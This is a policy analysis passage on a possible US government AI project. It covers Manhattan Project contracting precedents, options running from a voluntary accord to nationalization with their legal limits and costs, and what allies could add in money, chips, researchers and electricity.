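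DuPont's terms are the most famous. Critics had called the company a "merchant of death" for profiting from explosives in the First World War, and its directors did not want to be called that again. They agreed to build and run Hanford if the government covered the costs and took responsibility for the unusual hazards. DuPont would claim no patents, leave the atomic business after the war, and accept a fee of one dollar. It asked to leave the contract early and had to return 33 cents of the fee. General Electric took over the site in 1946.

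The one-dollar fee was an exception. Tennessee Eastman, for instance, received $22,500 a month plus an extra sum for each production unit it ran. The University of California handled payroll and purchasing at Los Alamos, which made the laboratory more acceptable to scientists who had refused to work there as Army officers.

The companies also contributed their own engineering judgment. DuPont's engineers insisted on about 500 more fuel channels in each Hanford reactor than the physicists thought necessary. When the first reactor shut down in September 1944 because a by-product of the reaction was absorbing too many neutrons, the operators were able to bring it to full power by adding fuel in the spare channels. Without those channels, the project might have lost months.

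The government owned the wartime project's facilities and made the decisions, but companies employed most of the workers. It was therefore not entirely state-run, nor was it a public-private partnership, because the companies did not invest in the plants, own them or sell what they made. The United States still runs most of its national laboratories this way, so a president who wanted to use this arrangement for AI would not have to invent it.

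### Where the comparison with AI fails

In 1942 no private industry was building nuclear weapons for profit. DuPont could accept a fee of one dollar because plutonium was a sideline it did not want, and its main business continued. An AI company that accepted the same terms would be giving up its main product. Belfield points out that executives at these companies hold much of their wealth in shares, so they would personally lose money from such a deal. The wartime government employed the leading physicists, mostly through universities, and hired companies for their engineering. Private investment has given AI companies both the scientists and the engineers, which would make it harder for officials to write the specification or judge a contractor's work. The Indian think tank ORF argues more broadly, in *The Manhattan Project for AI is a bad idea*, that the comparison with a government-led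 nuclear program fails because the private sector has done so much of the research.

Public money would also give the government less influence over companies than it did then. The whole Manhattan Project cost under 1 percent of US economic output in 1945, less than half the share of output that the largest technology firms are spending on compute clusters in 2026 alone. During the war, the government was the only possible customer for a bomb, and Groves could get scarce materials before almost everyone else. A DX rating would give an AI project similar priority, but the companies would still have other customers.

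The comparison may also understate how much the United States needs allies. Britain mainly contributed knowledge, which the Americans needed to receive only once. Allies today supply advanced chips and the machines that make them, and a project would have to keep buying these for every new cluster. Their position is closer to Britain's with uranium ore, so excluding them could harm the United States more now than it did in 1946. However, Britain's strong position in ore supplies did not guarantee it equal treatment.

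Finally, a bomb has one purpose, and dropping one is a distinct event. Two governments can agree not to use one without each other's consent, and both will know whether the agreement held. An advanced AI system would be in constant use for millions of tasks, some military but most not. Negotiators who copied the Quebec clause into an AI agreement would have to decide which uses needed consent and how allies could detect when the United States had not asked for it.

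## Choosing the role of companies, from contract to nationalization

Unlike DuPont during World War II, an AI company that joined a government project would be contributing its main product. The terms of joining would determine who owns the model weights, who decides on training and release, and who earns the money. The government would also need legal authority for its actions, and a president acting alone has less of that authority than people might assume from the phrase "Manhattan Project".

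These seven arrangements cover most proposals and are listed roughly in order of increasing state control. Each entry describes the usual case, since a contract can include almost any terms both sides accept.

| Form | Who owns the weights | Who decides on training and release | Who profits | Legal authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary accord | Company | Company | Company | None needed |
| Procurement contract | Company, unless the contract gives them to the government | Company, except for what the government orders | Company | Procurement law and money from Congress |
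| Priority orders | Company | Company, but government orders come first | Company | Defense Production Act |
| Minority equity stake | Company | Company's board; the government may have votes or a veto | All shareholders, including the government | Company's consent and probably an act of Congress |
| Partnership with agreed control | Company, under agreed limits | Company and government, on agreed terms | Company, perhaps with a government share | Contracts, and an act of Congress for large sums |
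| Government-owned, contractor-run plant | Government | Government | Government; the contractor earns a fee | Act of Congress and its funding |
| Nationalization | Government | Government | Government | Act of Congress and compensation |

The order is only rough because the government's control over a company doesn't always match its ownership. The US government has a "golden share" in U.S. Steel that lets it veto some of the company's decisions, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. A few percent of ordinary shares would give it no such veto. Congress could also require companies to get a license before they release a model, which would give the government control over releases without any ownership.

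The last two forms both produce a state-run project, but only nationalization takes over an existing company. In the other, the government would build its own laboratory and have to compete with private ones for chips and researchers.

### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The United States currently has the weakest form in the table. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes four layers of control. Each company monitors its models during training and use, has an internal team check that the monitoring works, hires an outside auditor, and sets up a committee of independent directors to oversee the team and the auditor. The government does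 not get model weights, profits or a vote on any release.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). A company that skipped its audit would not break any law. The accord's text only suggests that it may make sense "over time" to turn the commitments into legislation.

Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the director of the federal personnel office. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff, but nothing released so far gives it a role in enforcing the accord, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*. Clayton has said that the group will examine existing law and consider what Congress could do. An order that Trump signed on the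 day of the accord requires federal agencies to write "super intelligence" wherever they used to write "artificial intelligence", so the Force is a committee on AI policy and is not involved in building a superintelligence.

Voluntary arrangements can give a government some control. In June, Trump issued an order asking, but not requiring, companies to submit advanced models for a 30-day government review before release. Yet a month later, the White House was still deciding when OpenAI could release its most powerful models widely, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor*. Companies probably go along because the government is also their customer and potential regulator. Outsiders can't easily see or challenge this control, and it lasts only as long as the companies want the president's goodwill.

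Crowell & Moring warn that the accord may also raise antitrust concerns, because its signatories are competitors who have agreed to meet regularly to set standards. They note that plaintiffs have already sued over an alleged agreement among developers to "pace" their work. The Defense Production Act gives companies a defense against antitrust suits if they make a voluntary agreement under government supervision and follow the Act's procedure. So even companies that want to slow down together may need more government involvement than the accord provides.

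### Contracts and priority orders

Under a procurement contract, the government might buy access to an existing model, computing time or a model trained to its specification. The USCC recommended this form, and the Department of Energy's agreements with companies for the Genesis Mission are broadly similar. The government has a say over what it pays for, but the company decides everything else and can refuse conditions it dislikes. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began with such a refusal.

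The Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 at the start of the Korean War, gives the government more leverage. It is the basis for the DX ratings the USCC wanted. Belfield considers it the main law the government might rely on, but points out that it is designed mainly to make companies fill government orders before any others. It suits chips and electrical equipment well.

Using the act to obtain a laboratory's weights would be much harder. The rules for rated orders let a supplier turn down an order for an item it does not supply or a service it does not perform. A laboratory could argue that it sells access to its models and has never sold the weights. The government could reply that a copy of the weights is another way to deliver the same product. No court has settled this, and the answer would probably depend on how broadly judges in a crisis were willing to read a law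 about industrial supplies. The original act included a power to requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953.

### What a president cannot do alone

The leading case on government seizure of private companies also comes from the Korean War. In April 1952 the steelworkers' union was about to strike. President Truman feared a strike would leave the troops short of weapons, so he ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. The companies' managers were to keep running the mills for the government. The companies sued, and in June the Supreme Court ruled six to three against Truman in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*.

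Justice Hugo Black's opinion for the court held that a president's power must come from an act of Congress or the Constitution, and that neither authorized Truman's seizure. Two statutes allowed the government to take property under certain conditions, but its lawyers admitted that it had not met those conditions. In 1947, Congress had also considered letting presidents seize plants in labor disputes, and had decided against it. The court also refused to extend Truman's role as commander in chief to taking over factories at home.

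Later courts have relied more on a separate opinion by Justice Robert Jackson, which held that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the president acts against the will of Congress. A president who seized an AI company by executive order would at best be in the second situation. Truman lost even though the country was at war and the army was using up steel every day, so a president who could cite only a race with China would have a weaker case. The case would be stronger if an attack or a disaster had already happened.

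Seizing an AI laboratory would be harder to undo than seizing the steel mills. Truman held the mills for about eight weeks and then gave them back, so the companies recovered nearly everything they had lost. A government that held an AI laboratory for eight weeks could copy the weights and question the researchers. A court could order the government to delete the copy, but the company would have trouble checking that it had, and nobody could make officials forget what they had learned. The company would therefore need a judge to stop the seizure within hours or days.

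If Congress authorized a takeover, *Youngstown* would no longer be much of an obstacle, but the Fifth Amendment would still apply. Its takings clause allows the government to take private property for public use only if it pays "just compensation". Courts usually set this at the market price, which would make nationalization expensive.

The Takings Clause would probably cover model weights too. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, a 1984 case about pesticide data that a company had given to a regulator, the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can count as property under the clause. Weights that a company keeps secret look very similar. Even if the government took only a copy and left the company the original, a court would have to estimate how much this had reduced the weights' value, since a secret is valuable because others don't have it. By contrast, the government rarely has to compensate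 a company for ordinary safety rules, even costly ones, so regulation is much cheaper than ownership for a government that mainly wants to delay or block dangerous releases.

### The ownership dispute of 2026

In 2026 the argument about who should own AI companies entered ordinary politics, where it was mostly about money. The usual precedent is Intel. In August 2025 Trump called on the chipmaker's chief executive to resign over past ties to China. Days later he announced that the government would take about 10 percent of the company in return for up to $8.9 billion. By July 2026 Intel's shares had risen by nearly 400 percent, though Axios noted that chip stocks in general had also done well.

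Intel's deal gives the government very little control. The government has no seat on the board and has agreed to vote with the directors on most matters. The deal's legal basis is also hard to copy, because the money came through the CHIPS Act, which subsidizes chip factories, and no similar law covers AI laboratories. Axios judges that taking a stake in one would likely require an act of Congress.

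The administration has nevertheless acquired many stakes in other industries. In June the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, counted roughly 20 companies in which the government held stakes (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*). By late November its count was 41. Tad DeHaven, a policy analyst at Cato, told CBS News that the government had built this portfolio without congressional approval. Congress did approve the 2008 bank rescues.

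**Sanders's bill.** On 18 June Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act. It would impose a one-time 50 percent tax, payable in stock, on the largest AI companies and put the shares into a public fund. According to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, the fund would be worth about $7 trillion at current valuations. An annual dividend of 5 percent would come to about $350 billion, or just over $1,000 for each person in the country.

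A seven-member commission would manage the fund. The president would nominate its members from a bipartisan list provided by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. They would vote the public's shares to block decisions they considered harmful and to push for others. *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* also proposes that the government have equal representation on each company's board. Half the votes would normally be enough to block a proposal but not to pass one, so a split over a release would likely end in deadlock, which favors the status quo. This may suit Sanders, who wants the public to be able to slow AI down.

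The bill would cover many companies besides the AI laboratories. According to Leddy, in *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*, it applies to companies with more than $200 million in receipts from AI services, data centers, computing infrastructure or advanced robotics. A company with other businesses would have 90 days to separate its AI business from them, with no shared directors, officers or ownership. Google's advertising profits could then no longer fund its AI development, so the bill could change how companies finance frontier AI as much as who owns it.

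Calling the transfer a tax matters legally because the government does not pay compensation for taxes. Companies would almost certainly argue that a levy of half their stock is actually a taking of property, which would require compensation. They could also call it a direct tax, which the Constitution requires Congress to divide among the states by population unless it is a tax on income. The levy is so unusual that a court could rule for either side.

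When the bill came out, Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) described it as unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. Democrats have since won control of Congress for 2027, which improves the bill's chances of a hearing, but the president can still veto it.

OpenAI has proposed something much smaller. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, is floating the idea that the leading AI companies each give 5 percent of their equity to a US sovereign fund, according to *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026). The talks were at a very preliminary stage in July. OpenAI presents the stake as a way for the public to share in the gains from AI, but some investors told Axios that it looked like a publicity stunt or an attempt to win favor with the administration. A 5 percent shareholder can attend shareholder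 meetings and collect any dividends, but has little influence over a company's decisions.

**Trump's interest.** *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'* (Ma, 2026) reports that Altman first pitched the idea of a government stake to Trump in early 2025. In June 2026 Trump said that he had spoken to all the companies about making the American public a partner, and that people would like AI better as a result. His officials discussed having companies hand over shares voluntarily. In November he said that he would have "loved" to take a stake in Nvidia but worried about legal problems such as charges of insider trading. His own Nvidia holdings, worth tens of millions of dollars, create a further conflict of interest.

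A minority stake may even make the government a worse overseer. Officials who must decide whether to delay a model would know that a delay could lower the value of the public's shares. DeHaven argues more broadly that the government cannot be neutral toward companies it partly owns when "it buys from them, taxes them, and investigates them". Equal stakes in every leading developer, as OpenAI has suggested, would remove the temptation to favor one of them, but not the temptation to favor the whole industry over the people its products might harm.

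The shares would also probably not pay for much. OpenAI's internal documents projected losses of $44 billion between 2023 and 2029, according to press reports that Lichtenberg cites. He likens a public stake in companies with such large losses to a bailout, though the comparison is weaker if the government receives its shares free than if it buys them.

None of these plans would create a government AGI project. The government would hold shares, but it would not train models, guard data centers or bring the companies' researchers together. A 5 percent stake would offer little to someone who wants a project for national security, and even Sanders's proposed 50 percent stake is designed mainly to restrain companies and share their wealth.

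### The case for partnership

Belfield prefers an arrangement in which companies invest alongside the government and expect to profit. His first objection to the more forceful alternatives is that the government would have to either pay trillions for the companies at market prices or expropriate them, which would meet strong legal and political resistance. Investors are already putting up large sums because they expect a return. Belfield thinks a government would rather add this investment to its own than shut it out, much as recent administrations have used limited public funds to draw private money into clean energy.

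His second reason is that companies coerced by the government could tie up the project in court for years, while those that agree to terms have little to sue about. The third is a lack of state capacity. When he wrote in 2024, the US government had shown little interest in large nationalizations or state-run projects for decades, and had little experience with them.

Finally, a project needs companies and staff who want it to succeed, because a court can force a company to deliver chips but can't force a reluctant researcher to have good ideas. According to Belfield, technology companies also make up about a third of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Stopping them from profiting from AI could damage the whole stock market, and he doubts any administration would risk it.

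Most of this still holds, especially the argument from cost. The claim about lack of interest is out of date, since the administration now has dozens of stakes in companies and a president has openly considered more. The argument about capacity still stands, because owning a tenth of Intel takes none of the skills needed to run a laboratory.

The weak point of Belfield's plan is whether companies would join willingly. In a later phase, the remaining private and national projects could join the partnership, and suppliers would sell the best chips to it preferentially, or eventually exclusively, for a set period. A developer that stayed outside would then be unable to keep up, so although it could legally refuse, in practice it would have to join or stop working at the frontier. The first partners would probably foresee this and bargain hard over terms before investing.

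Belfield compares the structure to the F-35 fighter program, in which Lockheed Martin was the lead contractor and companies from the participating countries worked under it. He admits that the program is notorious for delays and cost overruns. The comparison is also too favorable, because only governments buy F-35s, while an AI company would want to use the same chips to serve other customers.

### Aschenbrenner's forecast

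Aschenbrenner's 2024 chapter in Situational Awareness predicts an arrangement somewhere between partnership and state control. He expects a few more leaps in capability to convince scientists and officials that superintelligence is close. He also expects frightening demonstrations, such as AI that helps novices make biological weapons or hacks critical systems on its own. The discovery that Chinese spies have penetrated the leading laboratories may be the final trigger. He predicts that around 2026 or 2027, the mood in Washington will turn somber and officials will begin to ask whether they need a Manhattan Project for AGI.

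In Aschenbrenner's scenario, the government then brings in the companies without formally seizing them. The laboratories "voluntarily" (his quotation marks) agree to merge. The cloud companies, the laboratories and the government form a joint venture, perhaps through defense contracts, and the Pentagon deals with it as it does with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. Congress provides trillions of dollars for chips and power. A core team of a few hundred researchers moves to a secure site, and the project is under way by 2027 or 2028. Aschenbrenner doesn't rule out literal nationalization, but he doesn't think it's necessary.

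Aschenbrenner expects the government to keep the military uses for itself and to let companies develop commercial ones once the most dangerous period is over. He compares this to Boeing, which built bombers for the military and then used the technology in the 707 airliner. He also concedes that his plan would give private companies an unusually large role in a weapon of mass destruction, since companies that make parts for nuclear weapons may never possess a complete one.

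His dates have not yet passed, so it is too early to call the forecast wrong. Officials are clearly more alarmed than they were in 2024, as he expected. But they have responded with a voluntary accord, and the companies remain separate, raising money from private investors. The fight over ownership is largely about jobs and the distribution of wealth, which he barely discusses. The forecast also depends on a shock large enough to overcome the companies' interest in staying independent, and each successful stock market listing gives them more shareholders who would resist a merger on bad terms.

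### The price of a buyout

Recent share prices allow an estimate of what nationalization with full compensation would cost. Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading in November 2026, and SpaceX, which owns xAI, about $1.95 trillion, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever* (2026). If OpenAI is worth $1.5 trillion, a little less than either, the three together would cost about $5.2 trillion, compared with the roughly $7 trillion the federal government spent in the 2025 fiscal year.

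| Share of all three companies | Price | Compared with annual federal spending |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | $260 billion | 4 percent |
| 10 percent | $520 billion | 7 percent |
| 51 percent | $2.65 trillion | 38 percent |
| 100 percent | $5.2 trillion | 74 percent |

Even a 10 percent stake would cost 58 times what the government agreed to pay for its share of Intel. The total includes SpaceX's rocket and satellite businesses, which the project wouldn't need, but leaves out Google and Meta, whose AI developers are parts of much larger companies. Sanders's estimate that half of the large AI businesses is worth $7 trillion suggests an upper figure of $14 trillion for all of them, or two years of federal spending.

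Comparing the purchase price with annual federal spending overstates the burden, because the government would own valuable companies afterward. The government would almost certainly borrow the money. At 4 percent interest, borrowing $5.2 trillion would cost about $208 billion a year, or 3 percent of federal spending. Any profits the companies kept earning could cover some of the interest.

The main difficulty with buying the AI companies is that the government would be paying full price for the profits investors expect them to make. Moving their chips and researchers from commercial work to a secret project would destroy much of that profit. If the government kept the commercial business going to protect its investment, it would face the same pressure to release products quickly that it was trying to escape.

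The government would also be buying things that don't last, since model weights go out of date within months and researchers can resign the day after the sale. The price is almost eight times the $670 billion that the largest technology firms are spending on computing in 2026. The government could build a very large cluster and offer researchers extraordinary salaries for much less than the companies would cost. So the buyout makes sense mainly if the government also wants to stop the private projects, which it could do more cheaply by law.

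### Arguments for and against nationalization

People who want public ownership have two different concerns. Sanders's is fairness: he argues that AI comes from the collective knowledge of humanity, so the public should own part of it and have a say in its development. The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Bill Summary*, which describes his bill, quotes Altman as saying that models learned from humanity's "collective experience". This is a good reason for the public to share in the profits, but it doesn't explain why the government should own the companies. As critics of the OpenAI offer pointed out, a tax on profits would also share the gains.

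Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence would at first be the most powerful military weapon in the world, and that a democracy shouldn't leave command of it to a chief executive or a nonprofit board. The law, the courts and the habits of the armed forces have long limited the government's power, while the special governance structures of AI companies, in his words, "collapsed the first time they were tested". This is the best argument for state control, but it depends on AI becoming as powerful as he expects. If AI matters only about as much as the internet, leaving it to a private chief executive is much less alarming.

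David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, warned in June that nationalization would speed up a merger of corporate and government power that had already begun. In his view, a government that owned AI could use it to watch citizens, rewrite history and withhold benefits from people who said the wrong things. He wrote that America would not really have won the AI race if it ended up with a Chinese-style system of social control. He partly blames AI company leaders for the popularity of Sanders's bill, because they talked so much about AI's dangers, and joked that he could almost support the bill as a "stupidity tax".

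Sacks and Aschenbrenner both fear a small group controlling extremely powerful AI, but they disagree about whether companies or the government would be more dangerous. Sacks's warning applies most clearly to a government that runs the AI systems the public uses every day. It applies less to a closed project whose results companies could later sell, which is closer to what Aschenbrenner has in mind. But the two arrangements are hard to keep separate, because officials who owned the weights of the best model could put it to other uses whenever they chose.

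Nationalization also removes the advantage of having several developers. If one company makes a serious mistake in training its models, the others may avoid or notice it. A single state developer would have no other developer to compare itself with, and the government would be regulating its own work. Supporters can answer that a single developer would have no domestic rival to race against and could take more time over safety. But a government that had nationalized the industry to beat China would probably order the developer to move quickly.

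For these reasons, nationalization is a poor first choice for a project that the government wants to start soon. A contract or partnership is quicker and cheaper, and the government can tighten its terms later. If the government nationalized a company and lost its staff, it would struggle to rebuild the company.

Each lighter form has its own signs of failure. The accord is failing if companies miss their audit deadlines without consequence, or release a model that their own auditor has criticized. With contracts, the warning sign is companies reserving their best models and researchers for other customers. A stake has backfired if officials approve releases more readily once the government owns shares. A partnership may be failing if the government never uses its agreed right to delay a training run, or if the company ignores the delay.

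## Estimating what allies would add

A US project could find most of the companies it needs at home, but much of what those companies buy comes from allied countries. Belfield expects allies to share the cost and to contribute chips, skilled people and electricity. Chips would be the hardest of these for the United States to replace. Sharing the cost was a good reason to include allies when he wrote in 2024, but it is a much weaker one now.

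### Money

When Belfield argued in 2024 for sharing the cost, he assumed that a company spending hundreds of billions of dollars on AI would be "betting the company". For comparison, he put the annual capital budget of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, at around $20–30 billion.

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to a Financial Times count, or an average of $181 billion each. Some of it has nothing to do with AI, and the rest funds many sites that serve paying customers, so none of the four is risking its survival on one training run. But companies now spend, within a year or two, an amount that Belfield thought might ruin them.

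Berg and Ho (2025) estimate the size of a national project in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, written for Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. They assume the project would receive the same share of the economy as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo program. The Manhattan Project took 0.4 percent of US GDP in its most expensive year, which would be about $122 billion today, and the Apollo program took 0.8 percent, or about $244 billion. Berg and Ho also assume that the project combines the private sector's computing power. They conclude that it could carry out a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027, about 500 times larger than any run known when they wrote.

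Their arithmetic is mostly right. They assume spending of $244 billion a year for three years, a fifth of it on things other than hardware, and chips whose performance per dollar improves by 30 percent a year. If the chips work at 40 percent of their peak speed for 100 days, this does come to 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Their second method projects Nvidia's sales and arrives at the equivalent of 27 million H100 chips. They estimate that a training run on those chips would use about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, but with the 40 percent figure from the first method it comes to 1.9 × 10²⁹, which is closer to their headline number.

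The date is now too early, because they counted from mid-2025 and no such project had started by late 2026. They also leave out the time that test runs take and the effect of such a large order on chip prices. They found that merging existing private clusters would by itself give the largest project four to five times as much computing power, and this smaller finding may be more useful now. The merger would require the companies' cooperation but no money from allies.

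An Apollo-sized project would cost about a third of what the four companies planned to spend in 2026, and a Manhattan-sized one about a sixth. The United States could afford either alone, since even the Apollo-sized project would cost around 3.5 percent of annual federal spending.

Allies could still pay a substantial share of the cost. In Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, MacAskill proposes eight founding members besides the United States: Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. Their combined GDP is about $20 trillion, compared with roughly $30 trillion for the United States. If every member paid the same share of its GDP, the eight would cover about 40 percent of the cost of an Apollo-sized project, or nearly $100 billion a year.

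No ally has offered anything close to this. Japan joined the Genesis Mission in June 2026, and according to the US Department of Energy's *United States and Japan Announce Historic $1 Billion Partnership*, each country plans to invest $500 million over five years. Japan's share is $100 million a year, which the four American companies spend in a little over an hour at their 2026 pace. An equal share of an Apollo-sized project would cost Japan about $20 billion a year, 200 times what it plans to invest in Genesis. The comparison is a little unfair to Japan, because the Genesis money is for scientific research and is weak evidence of what Japan would pay for a share in AGI.

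The European Union has discussed larger sums. In 2024 its Commission was reportedly considering spending €100 billion on AI research over five to seven years, or €14 billion to €20 billion a year. In February 2025 the Commission announced InvestAI, a plan to raise €200 billion, but it expected most of the money to come from private investors and set aside only €20 billion for very large AI computing sites.

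| Money | Per year |
|---|---|
| Capital spending planned by four US companies for 2026 | $725 billion |
| US project at Apollo's peak share of GDP | $244 billion |
| US project at the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP | $122 billion |
| Eight allies' part of an Apollo-sized project, at equal shares of GDP | about $100 billion |
| TSMC's capital spending in 2026 | $60–64 billion |
| EU research plan discussed in 2024 | €14–20 billion |
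| Japan's contribution to the Genesis Mission | $0.1 billion |

S&P Global (2026) reported the TSMC figure, which is the company's own guidance. One Taiwanese company is investing about three times what the EU was considering for the whole bloc, and it is doing so because it expects a profit.

Governments would probably borrow to pay for the project, and Belfield also suggests that lenders might charge less if several governments each borrowed a smaller amount. This would spread the risk that one government gets into financial trouble, but not the risk that the project fails, since all the loans would pay for the same project.

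The best remaining case for allied money is as insurance against a fall in private investment. Companies are spending $725 billion because they expect customers to pay for AI, and they could cut back quickly if demand fell short. A government that still wanted AGI for security reasons would then have to replace private money with public money, and allies could share the cost. For now, private investment reduces the government's bill more than any likely allied contribution would.

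### Chips

An AI chip depends on companies in several countries. An American company such as Nvidia designs the chip. Taiwan's TSMC prints the design onto thin disks of silicon called wafers, using machines that work with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes these machines. Japanese companies supply many of the wafers and most of the light-sensitive chemicals that coat them. The processor also needs stacks of fast memory, which come mainly from South Korea.

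| Input | Main suppliers | Could the United States replace it soon? |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia and other US companies | It already leads |
| EUV machines | ASML | No; US companies make other chipmaking tools, but not these |
| Wafers, chemicals and coating machines | Japanese companies such as Shin-Etsu and Tokyo Electron | In part, over several years |
| Manufacturing of the newest chips | TSMC | In part, through TSMC's own US plants and Intel |
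| Stacked memory | SK Hynix and Samsung | In part; Micron, the third supplier, is American |

Washington has put most of its effort into manufacturing. Chipmakers label each generation of their process in nanometers (nm), with smaller numbers for newer generations. TSMC's first plant in Arizona has made 4nm chips since late 2024. The company's chairman, C.C. Wei, announced in October that its second Arizona plant should start volume production of 3nm chips in the third quarter of 2027, slightly earlier than planned (UDN, *魏哲家：台積電亞利桑那州第二座晶圓廠 2027年第3季量產進度優預期*). In Taiwan, TSMC has made 2nm chips in volume since the end of 2025.

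The gap will narrow but probably not close. According to UDN, people in the industry expect the third Arizona plant to start making 2nm chips in 2028 at the earliest, at least a year ahead of the original target. TSMC has also applied for tax relief on a 2nm plant in Texas, which it has not committed to building. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC files for $22.6 billion Texas fab campus* notes that the plant would not open until 2031, six years after 2nm production began in Taiwan and about three years after the next full generation is due.

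In July TSMC promised another $100 billion for Arizona, raising its total US commitment to $265 billion (James 2026, *TSMC commits another $100 billion to Arizona*). The company planned for six Arizona plants to hold 30 percent of its capacity at 2nm and below, but Wei has said that this share will be hard to reach because TSMC is expanding faster in Taiwan and its American sites face labor shortages and air pollution rules. In October it had 13 advanced manufacturing and packaging plants under way in Taiwan and five or six overseas.

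Even the 30 percent would leave American buyers dependent on Taiwan. UDN's *台積電亞利桑那廠12/4辦擴建典禮 2奈米考慮落腳德州* reports that American customers account for about 77 percent of TSMC's revenue. If they bought the same share of its newest chips, including everything made in Arizona, the Arizona plants would meet about two-fifths of their demand. This estimate is rough because a customer's share of revenue can differ from its share of chip volume.

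A supporter of a national project could answer that the project does not need to supply every American customer. A DX rating could put its orders first at the Arizona plants, which are under US law even though a Taiwanese company owns them. The project could also use chips a generation old and pay more for electricity. This is a good answer for a project of moderate size, though other American companies would have to wait for their chips. But the Arizona plants would still need ASML's EUV machines, spare parts and engineers as much as plants in Taiwan do.

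Including allies would not remove the worst risk to the chip supply either, which is a war over Taiwan. Berg and Ho acknowledge that such a war could stop Nvidia from delivering the hardware their estimate requires. A membership agreement would not keep the Taiwanese plants running through a blockade. It would protect the supply only against decisions by the allies themselves, such as banning exports or accepting a better offer from someone else. Moving plants to the United States would protect against both war and allied decisions, but slowly.

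Taiwan is also the hardest ally to include. Belfield thinks it should join, but MacAskill leaves it off his list of founding members. He would let it invest under the name "Chinese Taipei", which it uses in some international bodies, perhaps at a reduced price in return for its chip plants. Under this plan, Taiwan might have less say than New Zealand, even though it contributes the most to the chip supply.

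### People and electricity

Belfield expects Britain and Canada to contribute AI researchers. Even without a treaty, American companies already employ many people from allied countries, and Google runs one of its main AI laboratories from London. A joint project would therefore add only the allied researchers whom a national project would fail to attract or would turn away.

Including allies could give the project quite a few more researchers. Belfield notes that many government facilities require citizenship, and sometimes birth in the country. If a national project applied that rule, it would lose foreign researchers who now work in American laboratories. MacAskill adds that foreign researchers might hesitate to help build AGI if the United States would end up wholly dominant. He thinks some of the best American researchers would also be more willing to join an international project and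 put up with its security rules. Neither author gives numbers or a survey, so the gain in researchers is a plausible guess. The leading laboratories could test it by asking their staff which kind of project they would join.

The shortage of factory workers is easier to see. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* names clean-room engineers, power-plant operators and specialists in chip materials, and recommends an agreement that lets skilled workers move easily between partner countries. This could ease the labor shortage in Arizona, and the countries could sign such an agreement without building AGI together.

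Belfield points to Canada, France and Scandinavia, which have cheap industrial electricity and plenty of capacity. But he also plans to keep the project's clusters in the United States, where the only allied electricity they could use is what Canada can export over the border. MacAskill's design would use allied electricity, since half the computing power would be in other founding countries, but it gives up some of the security of keeping everything on American soil.

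The United States may not need allies' help to power a single training run. Berg and Ho estimate that their 27 million H100 equivalents would draw 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City's average of 5.7. American companies were already planning 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity for 2027. The power plants might cost about $8 billion, which is small compared with the cost of the chips, and the government could use the Defense Production Act to give orders for the plants priority.

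Berg and Ho's estimate of 7.4 gigawatts is probably low. The 27 million chips would draw about 38 gigawatts at the power they give for today's H100 servers. They reach the lower figure by assuming that newer chips are much more efficient and that the chips work at 40 percent of capacity. But a chip doing 40 percent of its maximum arithmetic can still draw most of its maximum power. If the true figure were 15 gigawatts, the United States could probably still supply it, but perhaps not at one site by the date they give. Serving the finished model to many users would take additional power, and sites in allied countries would suit that work better than training.

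### Leverage in both directions

Because the United States needs allied chips and machines, allied governments could demand a place in the project. MacAskill lists what they could threaten:

- to withhold chips, EUV machines or other equipment;
- to supply China instead;
- to forbid their citizens to work on American AI projects;
- to close their markets to American AI products;
- to build an AGI project of their own.

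The Netherlands could carry out the first threat alone, because nobody else makes EUV machines. But the chips in American data centers would keep working, and existing factories could go on producing for a while with the machines they have. The embargo would hurt the project over the following year or two by keeping it from expanding. An embargo that began when AGI was almost finished would therefore come too late.

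The United States can retaliate with restrictions of its own, partly because it makes components of the same machines. ASML builds the light source for its EUV machines in San Diego, at a company it bought in 2013. American firms also supply many of the other tools in a chip plant. US export rules can require a license for foreign products that contain enough American parts or rely on certain American technology. Washington could therefore delay ASML's production, just as the Dutch government could delay deliveries to Arizona. Either move would reduce the world supply of advanced chips and help China catch up with both countries.

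A Taiwanese embargo is even less likely, because TSMC would lose about three-quarters of its revenue. Taiwan, Japan and South Korea also depend on the United States for their defense, and Belfield doubts that they could defend themselves or that Britain and France could protect them instead. Allies have more often cooperated with American chip policy than used their position against it. When the United States tightened its controls on chip exports to China in 2022, for example, it coordinated with the Netherlands and Japan.

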